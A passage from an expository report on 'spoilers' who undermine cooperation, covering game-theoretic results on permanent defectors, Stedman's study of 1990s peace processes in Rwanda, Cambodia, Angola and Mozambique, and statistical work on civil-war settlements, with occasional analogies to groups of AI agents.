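The threat works only if a player who meets a defector prefers to respond by defecting against later partners. In a large group where few players have defected so far, that player may do better to accept the loss and keep cooperating, which gives potential cheats less to fear. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) made the scheme more practical by having players use a public random signal, such as a number that everyone sees, to decide when to stop punishing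 and resume cooperating. Cooperation can then survive small amounts of noise.

A player who always defects is a much harder problem than an occasional mistake. The group can recover from a mistake after punishing for a while, but a permanent defector sets off a new wave of punishment every time the group starts cooperating again. Ellison acknowledged that one such "crazy" player would defeat the scheme, and that large populations were unlikely to be free of them.

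Experiments with people give mixed results even without a planted spoiler. Duffy and Ochs ran the game with groups of 6 and 14. Players who kept the same partner for a whole game learned to cooperate. When partners changed at random every round, defection soon became the norm, although some players cooperated conditionally and a few tried to coax the others back to cooperating. Camera and Casari found that anonymous groups could sustain cooperation. Their players mostly punished selectively, and some ways of monitoring and punishing cheats helped considerably. At least among people, then, conditional cooperation risks contagion but does not guarantee it.

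### Why the mere possibility of permanent defectors can be enough

Ellison's remark concerned one way of sustaining cooperation, so it did not rule out a cleverer scheme that could withstand the crazy player. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that, under certain conditions, no scheme can work in a large enough group.

They consider a group in which each player is either rational, meaning that it maximizes its own long-run payoff, or a commitment type, which in the prisoner's dilemma always defects. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

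- **The game is anonymous.** A player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others take each action, but not on which players they are.
- **Defectors do better than cooperators.** Whenever one player defects and another cooperates, the defector earns more in that round, by at least some fixed amount *c*.
- **The number of committed defectors is uncertain in a "smooth" way.** Roughly, having *n* of them is about as likely as having *n* + 1. This holds in large groups if each player independently has the same small chance of being one.

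Under these assumptions, as the group grows, rational players end up defecting almost all the time in every Nash equilibrium, however patient they are and however much they can observe about one another's past actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

In the proof, a rational player secretly imitates a committed defector, so a group with *n* committed defectors behaves exactly as if it had *n* + 1. The other players initially thought *n* + 1 about as likely as *n*, so they can't respond to the extra defector without also punishing the group in many cases where no rational player has cheated. The imitator therefore loses very little cooperation. In equilibrium, imitation can't leave a rational player better off, so committed defectors can't earn much more than rational players. But committed defectors earn at least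 *c* more in every round in which the rational players cooperate. The difference can stay small only if rational players cooperate very rarely.

The theorem also limits how often a group of a given size can cooperate. Δ measures how much one extra defector changes the probabilities of the possible totals, from 0 if it makes no difference to 1 if it is unmistakable. Rational players can cooperate in at most a fraction Δ(1 + *c*)/*c* of rounds, with early rounds counting for more. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, *c* is about one third for the game in the table above, so the limit is about 4Δ. If each player has a 2% chance of being a committed defector, the limits are as follows.

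| Players | Expected number of committed defectors | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | No limit from the theorem |
| 1,000 | 20 | 36% of rounds |
| 10,000 | 200 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1% |

These are upper limits on cooperation. The first row matters for small teams of AI agents. In a group of 50, one extra defector changes the odds enough for others to react, so the theorem doesn't rule out cooperation.

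The damage in the theorem comes from not knowing how many spoilers there are, and it can occur even when there are none. The theorem does not show that one known spoiler would wreck the deal. If everyone knew that the group contained exactly one committed defector, they could tolerate one defector and punish only when a second appeared, so a rational player could no longer hide by imitating the first.

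The assumption that defecting brings a higher payoff may also fail if cooperators can find one another and avoid defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow some pairs to meet more often than others, but with the payoffs used here, the most likely pair can be only about 1.4 times as likely to meet as the least likely pair.

The theorem also assumes that everyone except the commitment types is selfish. Some AI agents may keep their promises even when doing so is against their own interests, like the altruistic participants in the BAR model. In an extension of the theorem to groups that include such agents, they keep cooperating, but the selfish agents still defect nearly all the time if the group is large enough.

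Not every collapse of this kind is a loss. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the same approach to firms that try to keep prices high by restricting output. Some of the firms may compete instead, perhaps because they don't know the others are colluding. As the number of firms grows, the industry's total profits fall to zero. A large group of AI agents acting for sellers would have similar trouble fixing prices.

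### Why anonymity matters for large populations of AI agents

Agents can be anonymous in the theorem's sense even when their identities are known. In the shared forest, every agent might know which one cut too much. But if their only possible response is to cut more themselves, they hurt the culprit no more than anyone else. For the theorem not to apply, agents need a way to target the offender, such as refusing to deal with it.

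When agents can recognize their partners before they act, each can cooperate with partners that have always cooperated with it and defect against any that has cheated it. A committed defector then spoils only its own relationships. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that this strategy works with any number of committed defectors if the players are patient enough.

Two agents in a large population may rarely meet. With the payoffs in the earlier table, cheating a partner gains 10 points now and loses 10 at each later meeting, so cooperation is worthwhile only if the agent expects to meet that partner at least once more. If agents pair off at random, the agent must expect at least 999 further rounds in a population of 1,000, and almost a million in a population of a million. Contagious punishment needs far fewer rounds in a large population, but it fails when permanent defectors are present.

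Shared records could close this gap. Kandori's analysis implies that if everyone can see who has cheated, the victim doesn't need to meet the cheat again, because the cheat's next partner can punish them. But when Duffy and Ochs told players about their current partner's past actions or earnings, they found little evidence that this helped a cooperative norm develop.

Records also depend on lasting identities, and software can change its identity more easily than a person or an army can. An operator whose agent has a bad record could delete the agent and start a copy under a new name. The other agents would then have to be wary of every newcomer, even honest ones. The dormitory backup system avoided this problem because a trusted authority controlled who could join. On the open internet, where no such authority exists, a record attached to the agent's principal would be harder to escape than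 one attached to the agent.

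## What did peacemakers try, and what happened?

Peacemakers in the 1990s made concessions to spoilers, tried to teach them new rules, threatened them, and sometimes went ahead without them. Stedman compared five of these attempts, two in Cambodia and one each in Rwanda, Angola and Mozambique, and judged that only two succeeded. The success in Mozambique looks less complete today because the former rebels took up arms again in 2013.

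### Three strategies and when to use them

*Inducement* means giving a spoiler some of what it wants. A faction that says it is afraid may want more peacekeepers nearby, while one that says the terms are unfair may want money or government posts. Others want recognition that their cause was just. Stedman found that custodians often used inducement by default, without considering whether it suited the spoiler.

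*Socialization* means setting norms of acceptable behavior, such as respecting election results, and getting the spoiler to adopt them. The custodian rewards compliance, punishes violations and keeps arguing for the norms. It can address the faction's leaders directly, or ordinary citizens, who may then pressure the leaders. The norms also give it a basis for accepting some demands and rejecting others.

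*Coercion* means threatening or punishing a spoiler, or reducing its power to do harm. Custodians seldom used outright force, although NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs in 1995 and Indian peacekeepers tried to disarm the Tamil rebels in Sri Lanka. They more often chose one of two other forms:

- In the *departing-train strategy*, the custodian declares the spoiler's demands illegitimate and goes ahead on a fixed timetable without it. It protects those who take part and leaves the spoiler free to join.
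- In the *withdrawal strategy*, the custodian threatens to end its own involvement unless the parties comply. This works only on parties that want the custodian to stay.

Stedman matched these strategies to the three types of spoiler.

| Type | Recommended strategy | Risks of other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Inducement, if the other parties can accept its demands | Threats or force may provoke more violence |
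| Greedy | Long-term socialization, with penalties where necessary | Concessions alone invite new demands, and coercion alone ignores its real security needs |
| Total | Defeat by force, or a departing train | Concessions strengthen it, it calls bluffs, and it gains if the custodian withdraws |

In a group of AI agents that share computing credits, inducement could mean offering a stalling agent more credits. A departing-train strategy could mean setting a start date and running the project without any agent that has not signed up by then.

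A custodian that mistakes a total spoiler for a limited one may make concessions that help the spoiler prepare for war. The opposite mistake may make a permanent enemy of a party that the custodian could have satisfied.

### Rwanda: a threat that moved only one of two spoilers

In the Arusha Accords of August 1993, Rwanda's Hutu-led government agreed to merge its army with that of the mostly Tutsi rebels, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF). The RPF would supply half the officers and 40% of the other soldiers. These terms reassured the RPF but angered the Hutu extremists of the CDR. Both signatories hoped that a strong UN force would restrain the extremists. The UN, which had just had a bad experience in Somalia, sent a smaller force than the parties had agreed on.

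On January 11, 1994, the force's commander, General Roméo Dallaire, cabled headquarters with a warning from a government defector. The defector had described militias trained for genocide, lists of moderate Hutu politicians to assassinate, and a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that the UN would leave. Dallaire asked to search for hidden weapons on his own, but headquarters allowed searches only in cooperation with local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated.

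Observers disagreed about whether President Habyarimana was delaying the power-sharing government because he was afraid or because he was an extremist himself. US officials close to the talks saw no split between him and the extremists, and assumed that if he complied, his followers would too. In late March, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the parties carried out the accords.

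The threat and other diplomatic pressure persuaded Habyarimana to promise on April 6 that he would install the new government. Assassins killed him as he returned to the capital that night. The Presidential Guard and the CDR then murdered almost all the moderate Hutu leaders, and their militias began killing Tutsi throughout the country. The Guard also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. The UN responded by reducing its force. For two months, the UN and the United States urged the RPF and the Guard to agree to a ceasefire and return to negotiations.

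Stedman concluded that the UN had failed to distinguish Habyarimana, a limited spoiler who needed protection from extremists, from the CDR, a total spoiler. The UN's threat would also have punished the RPF and the moderates, who had not caused the delay. But the defector's warning came more than two months before the threat, so the threat cannot have given the extremists the idea of genocide. At most, it made them more confident that nobody would stop them.

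Stedman thought that only a larger and more active UN force, clear threats against the extremists and steps to weaken their militias might have prevented the killing. Nobody can test that claim, and few governments were willing to supply such a force. Still, the claim fits the rule that the custodian should protect the parties to an agreement from a total spoiler before pressing them to carry it out.

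Stedman put the dead at more than 800,000. Newer studies give lower figures for Tutsi victims. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, used local records to correct a 1991 census that had undercounted Tutsi, and estimated that about 812,000 would have been living in Rwanda in July 1994 without the genocide. Subtracting the 150,000 to 250,000 survivors leaves 562,000 to 662,000 dead. McDoom (2020), in *Contested counting*, estimated 491,000 to 522,000. Neither range includes the Hutu who died, so the total was higher. Even the lowest of these figures is about 50 times the toll of the three-year civil war that the accords were meant to end.

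### Cambodia: an election without the Khmer Rouge

Four Cambodian factions signed the Paris Peace Accords in October 1991, under pressure from foreign patrons that had tired of the war. One was the Khmer Rouge, whose rule in the 1970s had caused nearly 2 million deaths. Another was the State of Cambodia, the government in power, led by Hun Sen. The accords required the factions to disarm while a UN mission, UNTAC, supervised the administration and organized an election.

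The Khmer Rouge cooperated only now and then. In May 1992, its soldiers blocked a convoy carrying UNTAC's head, Yasushi Akashi, and its military commander, General John Sanderson. In June, the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm. It complained that Vietnamese forces were still in the country and that UNTAC had not taken control of the government's administration.

The second complaint had some merit, and the Khmer Rouge also had reasons to be afraid. Conciliation Resources' *Between war and peace* describes how a mob organized by the governing Cambodian People's Party (CPP) nearly lynched the Khmer Rouge's representative when he arrived in the capital. Less than a month after the accords, the CPP agreed to form a coalition with the royalist party, FUNCINPEC, regardless of how many seats each won.

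Akashi asked what it would take to satisfy the Khmer Rouge. He found that its demand for the removal of "foreign forces" meant expelling ethnic Vietnamese civilians as well as soldiers. It also wanted UNTAC to dismantle the government's entire administration, which UNTAC did not have the staff to replace. Akashi concluded that the Khmer Rouge was trying to gain from the peace process what it had failed to win in battle or negotiations. Interviews with its leaders and soldiers also suggest that it supported the process only as a route back to power.

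UNTAC's deputy military commander wanted a show of strength. Akashi and Sanderson refused, partly because the countries supplying the troops had not agreed to fight a war. Akashi also feared that weakening the Khmer Rouge would tempt the government to seek outright victory. They decided to hold the election without the Khmer Rouge.

Sanderson moved peacekeepers to protect the vote and used soldiers from the other factions to help. Over objections from UN headquarters, UNTAC set up a radio station to assure voters that their ballots would be secret. China and Thailand, which had supported the Khmer Rouge, publicly backed the election. The election took place in May 1993, and the Khmer Rouge remained free to rejoin the process.

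Accounts differ on how hard the Khmer Rouge tried to prevent the vote. Stedman writes that it increased its attacks that spring but launched no offensive against the election, while Conciliation Resources describes an unsuccessful military campaign to derail it. The group failed to stop the election and then declined. It split in 1996, its own soldiers rebelled and deposed its leader, Pol Pot, in 1997, and its last forces surrendered by 1999.

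Stedman thought the Khmer Rouge's decline vindicated the strategy. The election probably helped by depriving the group of international support, but other events contributed too. China had already stopped aiding it after the 1991 accords, and Lutz (2023), in *Hun Sen Wins Cambodian Elections*, credits a coalition formed in 1998 with making the final surrender easier.

### How the remedy for one Cambodian spoiler helped another

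The State of Cambodia was also breaking the accords it had signed. While UNTAC's troops guarded the election against the Khmer Rouge, the government's police attacked and murdered its electoral opponents. According to Conciliation Resources, violence organized by the CPP killed about 100 members of two opposition parties in 1992 and 1993.

Akashi mostly responded with private persuasion. He did not use UNTAC's power to remove or transfer obstructive officials, and its head of civil administration resigned in frustration. Akashi feared that hardliners would rebel against Hun Sen if the UN pushed too hard, although his own staff thought Hun Sen was firmly in control. This was in effect inducement, because the government kept the benefits of the process while breaking its rules.

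FUNCINPEC won the election anyway, with about 45% of the vote to the CPP's 38%. The CPP alleged fraud, some of its officials declared one region independent, and riots threatened UN staff. According to Northern Illinois University's *Cambodia Since April 1975*, Prince Norodom Sihanouk proposed a compromise that gave each of the two parties 45% of the government posts. Hun Sen and FUNCINPEC's leader, Prince Norodom Ranariddh, would both be prime ministers.

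The assembly's rules made some compromise hard to avoid. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that a new constitution needed a two-thirds majority, or 80 of the 120 seats. FUNCINPEC had 58 seats and the two smallest parties had a combined 11, so they needed votes from the CPP's 51 members. The CPP could therefore block a constitution, but that did not entitle it to an equal share of the government. Stedman attributes the CPP's generous terms to the UN's fear of renewed war.

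The settlement did not satisfy Hun Sen for long. He ousted Ranariddh by force in 1997 and won an election the following year. In June 2026, Xinhua (2026) still described him as president of both the CPP and the Cambodian Senate.

The Khmer Rouge's departure helped the government. Conciliation Resources points out that it halted disarmament for every faction, which favored the government, whose army was by far the largest. Continued fighting also made it easier for the government to use violence against the opposition. And with the Khmer Rouge gone, UNTAC needed to keep the government in the peace process, because the government controlled almost all the territory where UNTAC operated.

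Much of this harm came from the Khmer Rouge's decision to leave, so a different UN strategy might not have prevented it. But Stedman thought Akashi had more leverage than he realized. The government also needed the UN, because an internationally supervised election offered it recognition and support it could not gain by fighting.

A group of AI agents could run into the same difficulty. Suppose a pact among four agents needs at least three to continue. While all four take part, no single agent can end it by leaving. If the operator expels one for cheating, any of the remaining three can end the pact by leaving, and can therefore demand more in return for staying.

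### Angola: concessions to a party that thought it could win

Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed the Bicesse Accords in May 1991. The accords provided for a single national army and an election, but guaranteed the loser neither ministries nor provincial governorships. Each side had rejected power-sharing because it expected to win. *Peace building and spoilers* argues that ill-conceived peace processes can encourage spoiling. The Bicesse Accords are a plausible example because they offered the loser so little.

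The UN had a small budget and left the parties to demobilize their own troops. By May 1992, about 70% of an estimated 160,000 soldiers had reported to assembly points, but only 6,000 had been discharged. UNITA's army stayed disciplined, while desertion and drunkenness weakened the government's army. In August, UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, told officials in Washington that his generals thought they could take the country in a surprise attack.

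In the election that September, President José Eduardo dos Santos won about 49.5% of the vote to Savimbi's 40%, just short of the majority needed to avoid a runoff. Savimbi alleged fraud, but international observers found none, and a separate UN count matched the official result. UNITA withdrew its generals from the joint army and began seizing territory.

US diplomats in Angola believed that Savimbi wanted complete power, and they recommended an ultimatum backed by the threat of force. Officials in Washington, some of whom had long-standing ties to Savimbi, thought he only wanted a better deal. Their view prevailed, and the United States pressed the Angolan government to share power. South Africa's foreign minister separately proposed shelving further elections and forming a government of national unity.

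These proposals rewarded UNITA for returning to war. The accords would have guaranteed it no share of the government if it had accepted defeat peacefully, but after it attacked, outside powers tried to secure it a share. Stedman argues that this convinced Savimbi the rest of the world would tolerate the war.

Savimbi could also pay for the fighting himself because UNITA controlled diamond mines. Supporters in neighboring countries supplied it with weapons and fuel. Outsiders could offer extra money or power, but they could not easily cut off UNITA's diamond income or its supplies. Savimbi returned to negotiations in November 1993, after the government's army had recovered lost ground, the United States had recognized the government, and the UN had imposed sanctions.

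Stedman classed UNITA as a greedy spoiler, but he also describes Savimbi as seeing the war in all-or-nothing terms and paying little attention to costs, both marks of a total spoiler. Later events support the view that Savimbi was a total spoiler. Tufts University's *Angola* recounts that he turned down the vice presidency in 1997. The war resumed in 1998 and ended only after government troops killed him in February 2002.

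There is also evidence that opportunity mattered more than type. Stedman thought inducement might have worked if UNITA had been militarily weak in October 1992 and outsiders had controlled all the available rewards. Fear may have helped keep the war going too. After UNITA returned to fighting, people armed with knives, clubs and guns went door to door in the capital, killing suspected UNITA supporters.

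Stedman's figure of about 300,000 deaths in this phase of the war is uncertain. Tufts University lists a UN estimate of 450,000 to 500,000 civilian deaths for October 1992 to December 1993 alone, and a World Bank count of about 49,000 deaths for 1991 to 1995. The figures may differ partly because some include deaths from hunger and disease, which killed far more Angolans than combat did.

### Mozambique: money, recognition and a late warning

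Mozambique's government and the rebel movement RENAMO made peace in October 1992. Stedman puts the war's death toll at 800,000, while the website of the later Maputo Accord puts it at more than 1 million. RENAMO soon started stalling. At first it could blame the late arrival of UN peacekeepers, but then it boycotted the peace process for three months. In June 1993, its chief negotiator demanded money at a donors' conference and made a veiled threat of war, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Donor Support*. The donors pledged another $70 million for the peace process.

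The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, had learned from the mediators that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for democracy. Many who knew of RENAMO's atrocities doubted that its aims were so modest. Ajello nonetheless combined inducement with socialization. Leaders of neighboring countries met Dhlakama and treated him as a legitimate politician, but made clear that his standing depended on his keeping the agreement.

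Ajello also had a $15 million fund from Italy to help RENAMO become a political party, and he could release the money as RENAMO complied. The United Nations described its fund for this purpose as a first for a peacekeeping operation. In *Peace still fragile*, Crawford (1994) reported that a $7.5 million UN trust fund for political parties was too small and too restrictive for Dhlakama's needs. The two amounts may be separate funds or different stages of the same one.

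The concessions kept RENAMO in the process but encouraged it to ask for more, and Ajello gave in to several demands that went beyond the agreement. In October 1993, he made clear that the peace process would continue only if RENAMO met its obligations. RENAMO renewed its promises, and progress resumed.

The same threat became less believable as the election approached. By then the UN had spent $800 million on the peace process, and RENAMO did not expect it to leave before the vote. A threat to withdraw tends to weaken as the custodian invests more, because the custodian has more to lose by leaving.

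RENAMO tried to boycott the election in October 1994. The UN had never said how far its concessions would go, so Zimbabwe and South Africa told Dhlakama that they would not accept obstruction. The UN and the United States appealed to his wish to be seen as a democrat and promised to investigate any fraud. RENAMO returned to the election, lost, and took its seats in parliament.

RENAMO was also in a poor position to fight. It had no diamond mines, and its former patron, South Africa, wanted the war to end. Both sides had kept several thousand troops, enough to do damage but not to win quickly. These facts could explain much of RENAMO's restraint even if Dhlakama's ambitions had been larger than Ajello thought.

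Stedman's account ends with RENAMO disarmed and in opposition, but later sources show that the disarmament was far from complete. When fighting resumed in 2013, many observers were surprised at how easily RENAMO rearmed, according to Chatham House, a research institute in London. By one estimate, between three and four million weapons were in circulation when the civil war ended. Ajello later admitted he had feared that forcing RENAMO to disarm would undermine the peace.

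Dhlakama could still call up aging former fighters two decades after the war. An anthropologist estimated that about 3,000 of them lived in one district, where they had no financial support from the party and were waiting for it to provide benefits. Vines (2019), in *Prospects for a Sustainable Elite Bargain in Mozambique*, called the agreement due that August the third attempt to end the armed conflict between the two sides.

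Mozambique went almost two decades without a return to war after the 1994 election, which was a substantial achievement. But the money and recognition had not removed RENAMO's ability to fight. The *Mozambique case study* from the UK government's Stabilisation Unit calls the bargains between the two parties cyclical, as one would expect if a party had learned that it could reopen a deal by threatening violence.

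### What separated success from failure

| Spoiler and Stedman's type | Main strategy | Position of outside powers | Independent resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR, total | Threat of withdrawal | Divided | Allies in the army and government | Genocide |
| Khmer Rouge, total | Departing train | United behind the election | Gems and timber | Marginalized, then collapsed |
| State of Cambodia, greedy | Inducement | Mostly tolerant of its abuses | Control of the state | Kept power after losing the election |
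| UNITA, greedy | Inducement | No united stand against it | Diamonds | Returned to war |
| RENAMO, limited | Inducement and socialization | United behind the election | Few | Joined parliament, fought again from 2013 |

In both successes, the custodians diagnosed the spoiler correctly early on. Akashi did this by asking the Khmer Rouge what it wanted and working out what would happen if the UN agreed. This was more informative than debating whether its leaders were moderates. In Rwanda and Angola, the custodians had warnings from defectors and their own staff but chose more comfortable interpretations, partly because of old loyalties and an unwillingness to commit the resources for a tougher response.

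Agreement among outside powers made it harder for a spoiler to find another sponsor. China and Thailand backed the Cambodian election, whereas French weapons reached Rwanda in January 1994 in violation of the accords. But agreement helps only if the agreed policy restrains the spoiler. China and several Southeast Asian governments pressed UNTAC to limit its human rights work in Cambodia to education and training, which made it easier for Hun Sen's government to continue its abuses.

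Control of the spoiler's resources matters most when the custodian is trying to buy cooperation. RENAMO needed Ajello's money, while Savimbi could refuse any offer and keep selling diamonds. The Khmer Rouge also had its own income, from gems and timber, but UNTAC's plan did not depend on its consent. A custodian that cannot cut off a spoiler's income may therefore do better to design an agreement that can proceed without the spoiler.

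Concessions also need a stated limit. Nobody set a clear one for Savimbi in 1992, and Hun Sen's party learned that it could lose an election and still demand half the government. Neighboring states set a firm limit for RENAMO, but only at the last moment. An earlier limit might have spared Ajello some of RENAMO's repeated demands, though it could also have driven RENAMO away while it still had more of its troops.

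Parties that comply also need protection, because keeping an agreement can make them easier targets. Peacekeepers in Cambodia guarded the election from the Khmer Rouge but did much less to protect opposition parties from the government's police. Rwanda's moderates had no effective protection when they were about to take office.

### How far five cases can go

There are too few cases to work out how much each condition contributed. RENAMO faced united neighbors, had little money and perhaps limited aims, and any of these might explain why it accepted defeat. Stedman also acknowledged that the cases influenced one another. The governments around Mozambique planned for the possibility that the election would be rejected because they had seen what happened in Angola, and some UN officials worked on more than one of the missions.

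The five cases leave several parts of his matching rule untested. In these cases, peacemakers did not use force to defeat a spoiler, so the advice to use it against total spoilers rests on reasoning alone. They also did not try sustained socialization on a greedy spoiler. The UN was the main custodian in all five, at a time when the end of the Cold War had made the great powers unusually willing to cooperate.

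A more basic problem is that Stedman decided both what type each spoiler was and whether the strategy had worked. He writes that the UN's threat forced Habyarimana to reveal himself as a limited spoiler, so Stedman inferred the type from Habyarimana's response to the strategy. His label for RENAMO is also doubtful. The group kept making new demands as long as the UN kept granting them, which fits the definition of a greedy spoiler at least as well.

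If RENAMO was a greedy spoiler, the only case where inducement succeeded no longer supports the rule that inducement works only on limited spoilers. It would instead suggest that concessions can work on a greedy spoiler that has little money and faces a credible final warning.

Stedman's measure of success is also awkward, because he judged each strategy by whether the spoiler ended up weaker or stronger than its opponents. By that test, Rwanda might count as a success, because the RPF defeated the extremists within months. He rightly called it a failure, but that judgment depends on how many people died. For a custodian, the more useful measures are how much harm the spoiler did and whether the agreement lasted.

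Stedman called his findings provisional but thought they were robust because the successes were hard cases. In 1991, few analysts expected the Khmer Rouge to collapse within seven years, and most experts on the region doubted that RENAMO would become a peaceful opposition party. That makes luck a less likely explanation for the successes, but it does not show that matching the strategy to the type of spoiler produced them.

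## Do the lessons hold beyond a handful of cases?

Studies of many civil wars support some of the lessons from the 1990s. Armed groups outside a peace agreement often keep fighting, and wars last longer when more parties can block a settlement. But there is little evidence that violence by these outside groups usually leads the signatories to fight one another again. Whether spoilers cause more violence is therefore a separate question from whether they end the agreement.

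### Violence outside an agreement and peace inside it

In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) examined both questions using 82 peace agreements from 40 conflicts between 1989 and 2004. Fighting counted as renewed when battles between a government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year. Nilsson recorded whether any group was fighting the government and, separately, whether any of the groups fighting had signed the agreement.

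Colombia shows why the distinction matters. A rebel group called the EPL made peace in 1991, and its conflict with the government stayed below the threshold until 2004. Two other groups, the FARC and the ELN, did not sign and kept fighting, so peace failed immediately by the first measure but lasted 13 years by the second.

| Comparison | Difference in the risk of renewed fighting | Statistically significant? |
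|---|---|---|
| Agreements that leave a group out, compared with those that include all: fighting by anyone | 84% higher | Yes |
| The same agreements: fighting between signatories | 25% lower | No |
| Groups that did not sign, compared with groups that did | Twice as high | Yes |
| Signatories while an outside group is fighting, compared with signatories while none is | 5% higher | No |

Nilsson argues that signatories know which groups have refused to sign and expect them to go on fighting, so that violence gives the signatories no new reason to abandon the deal. In Burundi, three rebel groups that signed an agreement in 2000 kept the peace while two others fought on.

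The results for signatories are less certain than they look because signatories returned to fighting only about 30 times. In the last comparison, Nilsson's figures are compatible with anything from a 60% lower risk to more than double the risk, so they show no clear effect but don't rule one out.

Signatories can also split. Johnson argues in *Causal Pathways of Rebel Defection from Negotiated Settlements* that an excluded group can make it easier for a faction of a signatory to defect, because the faction has an ally to join. Data that track each rebel group's conflict with the government can miss such defections. Nilsson counts the Philippines' 1996 agreement with the MNLF, a Muslim separatist movement, as a success for the signatories, although a faction that emerged from the MNLF fought the government.

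Evidence on terrorism is less reassuring. American University's *Spoiling for a Fight* (2016) describes a study of a large database of civil conflicts by the political scientists Michael Findley and Joseph Young. They found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes, and that attacks after a lull often precede a return to war. They did not try to establish the attackers' motives, so some attacks may have been bids for a seat at the talks. Attacks may also be an early sign of a war that was about to resume anyway.

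Both findings can be true. Nilsson's data begin after an agreement is signed, so they leave out any talks that terrorism had already destroyed. Signatories who expected violence may also withstand it more easily than the negotiators in Kydd and Walter's model, who are still unsure of each other. *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils?* (Findley, 2007) examined civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and found that the causes and effects of spoiling differed between stages of a peace process.

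Reiter (2016), in *Fighting over peace*, goes further and argues that spoiling can strengthen an agreement, because violence can expose a flaw in the terms or a failure to carry them out, and push the parties to recommit. Nascimento (2018), reviewing the book in *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers*, reports that Reiter studied 300 agreements signed since the early 1990s and found spoiling to be a serious threat only in specific circumstances. But when an agreement survives a crisis, the crisis can look useful in hindsight even if it didn't help. The parties that recommitted after an attack may already have been the most determined to keep the agreement.

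### The cost of needing everyone's consent

Including outsiders may reduce the violence if they cause so much of it, but each additional party whose consent is necessary makes agreement harder to reach. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham 2006) used monthly data on the parties to every civil war begun since the Second World War, and found a strong correlation between a war's length and its number of "veto players", the parties that must approve a settlement. With more veto players, fewer deals suit everyone, each party knows less about what the others would accept, and holdouts become more of a problem.

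A war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two, according to *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace* (Cunningham, 2011). Cunningham's book *Barriers to Peace in Civil War* (2011), which covers more than 200 wars, also reports that wars with more veto players kill more people and are followed by shorter periods of peace.

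The causation could also run the other way, because a long war gives armed groups more time to split. Monthly data help by showing how many parties there were at each point, but a war that is hard to settle for some other reason may still last longer and attract more factions. Having few combatants also doesn't make an agreement safe. Rwanda's war had only two combatants, and they signed relatively early, but the extremists of the CDR were not among them.

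Cunningham's results are compatible with Nilsson's. A group that can continue a major war by itself keeps its veto whether or not it is included. Many of the groups that governments leave out are probably too weak to do that. A custodian therefore needs to ask whether the agreement can work without a party, as the UN did when it held Cambodia's election without the Khmer Rouge.

### Foreign states as spoilers

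Many of the outside powers that Stedman treated mainly as custodians had armed one side during the war. Cunningham (2010), in *Blocking Resolution*, found that foreign states made civil wars substantially longer when they intervened to pursue their own goals, an effect much larger than that of foreign intervention in general.

Ogutcu-Fu's *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* examines whether such states go on to undermine the peace. It covers 98 agreements signed between 1985 and 2004, 58 of which failed. In 27 of the 44 conflicts, more than one foreign state had backed a side.

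A government rarely announces that it wants an agreement to fail, so Ogutcu-Fu inferred each backer's attitude from its trade with the postwar government and from news reports of its actions toward that government. The reported actions were scored from −10 for the most hostile to 8.3 for the most cooperative. The risk of failure was about 17% lower when the backers' average score was one point higher, and about 18% higher when their scores were one point further apart. Typical differences between cases were smaller than a point. In an agreement's third year, for example, a typical improvement in the backers' behavior reduced the risk from about 11% to 9%.

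The main weakness is that trade and friendly relations may result from peace. Companies invest where they expect no war, and diplomats praise agreements that are working. Ogutcu-Fu tested whether the conditions that drew foreign states into a war also explained the later failure of the agreement, and found no sign that they did. But that test does not address whether good relations follow from a durable peace. In the same test, only disagreement between the backers' trade relations remained statistically significant.

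### Why concessions can lead to more violence

Violence sometimes rises after a government makes concessions. The Basque separatist group ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people from 1978 to 1980. Bueno de Mesquita's 2005 article *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* offers an explanation in which nobody becomes more violent.

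The model divides a militant movement into moderates and extremists, who value victory more than the moderates do. When the government offers concessions, the moderates accept and lay down their arms, but the extremists refuse. The two factions compromised on the level of violence while both were fighting, but once the moderates leave, the extremists set it alone.

The government may still gain because former militants know how the movement works and can help suppress those who remain in it. This help also makes the government's promises believable, because the moderates can stop helping if it breaks its word. The government can withdraw the concessions if they stop.

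Suppose the extremists want 60 attacks a year, the moderates want 20, and their equal influence results in 40. After the moderates leave, attacks rise to 60 a year. If the moderates' help raises the government's yearly chance of defeating the movement from 10% to 30%, the conflict's expected length falls from ten years to a little over three. The expected total falls from 400 attacks to 200, if we ignore the chance that the militants win. With these numbers, the concession reduces the expected number of attacks if the government's yearly chance of victory rises above 15%.

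The government therefore cannot make peace with every faction at once. If nobody were still fighting, it would no longer need the moderates' help, so they could no longer rely on its promises.

In Kydd and Walter's model, extremists attack to wreck the negotiations, so the violence should subside when the talks end. Bueno de Mesquita instead predicts that it will last until the government defeats the remaining militants. ETA's death toll stayed high well into the 1990s, which fits Bueno de Mesquita's prediction better. But he chose ETA as an example because violence had risen, and Spain's transition to democracy might have produced both the autonomy and the killing. The rise isn't inevitable even in his model, since the extremists may lose money and supporters when the moderates leave.

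Broader evidence supports the first step, the split. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020), in *Fueling Factionalism?*, argue that peace processes make civil wars more likely to end but also rebel groups more likely to break up. Factions may leave when their leaders begin talks, sign an agreement, or start to carry it out.

The same thing could happen among AI agents. Suppose five agents are jointly refusing a split of computing credits, and a better offer satisfies the three with the smallest demands. The average demand of those still refusing will rise even if no agent has changed its demand. A custodian who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the concession had made the agents greedier.

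### Colombia after the FARC agreement

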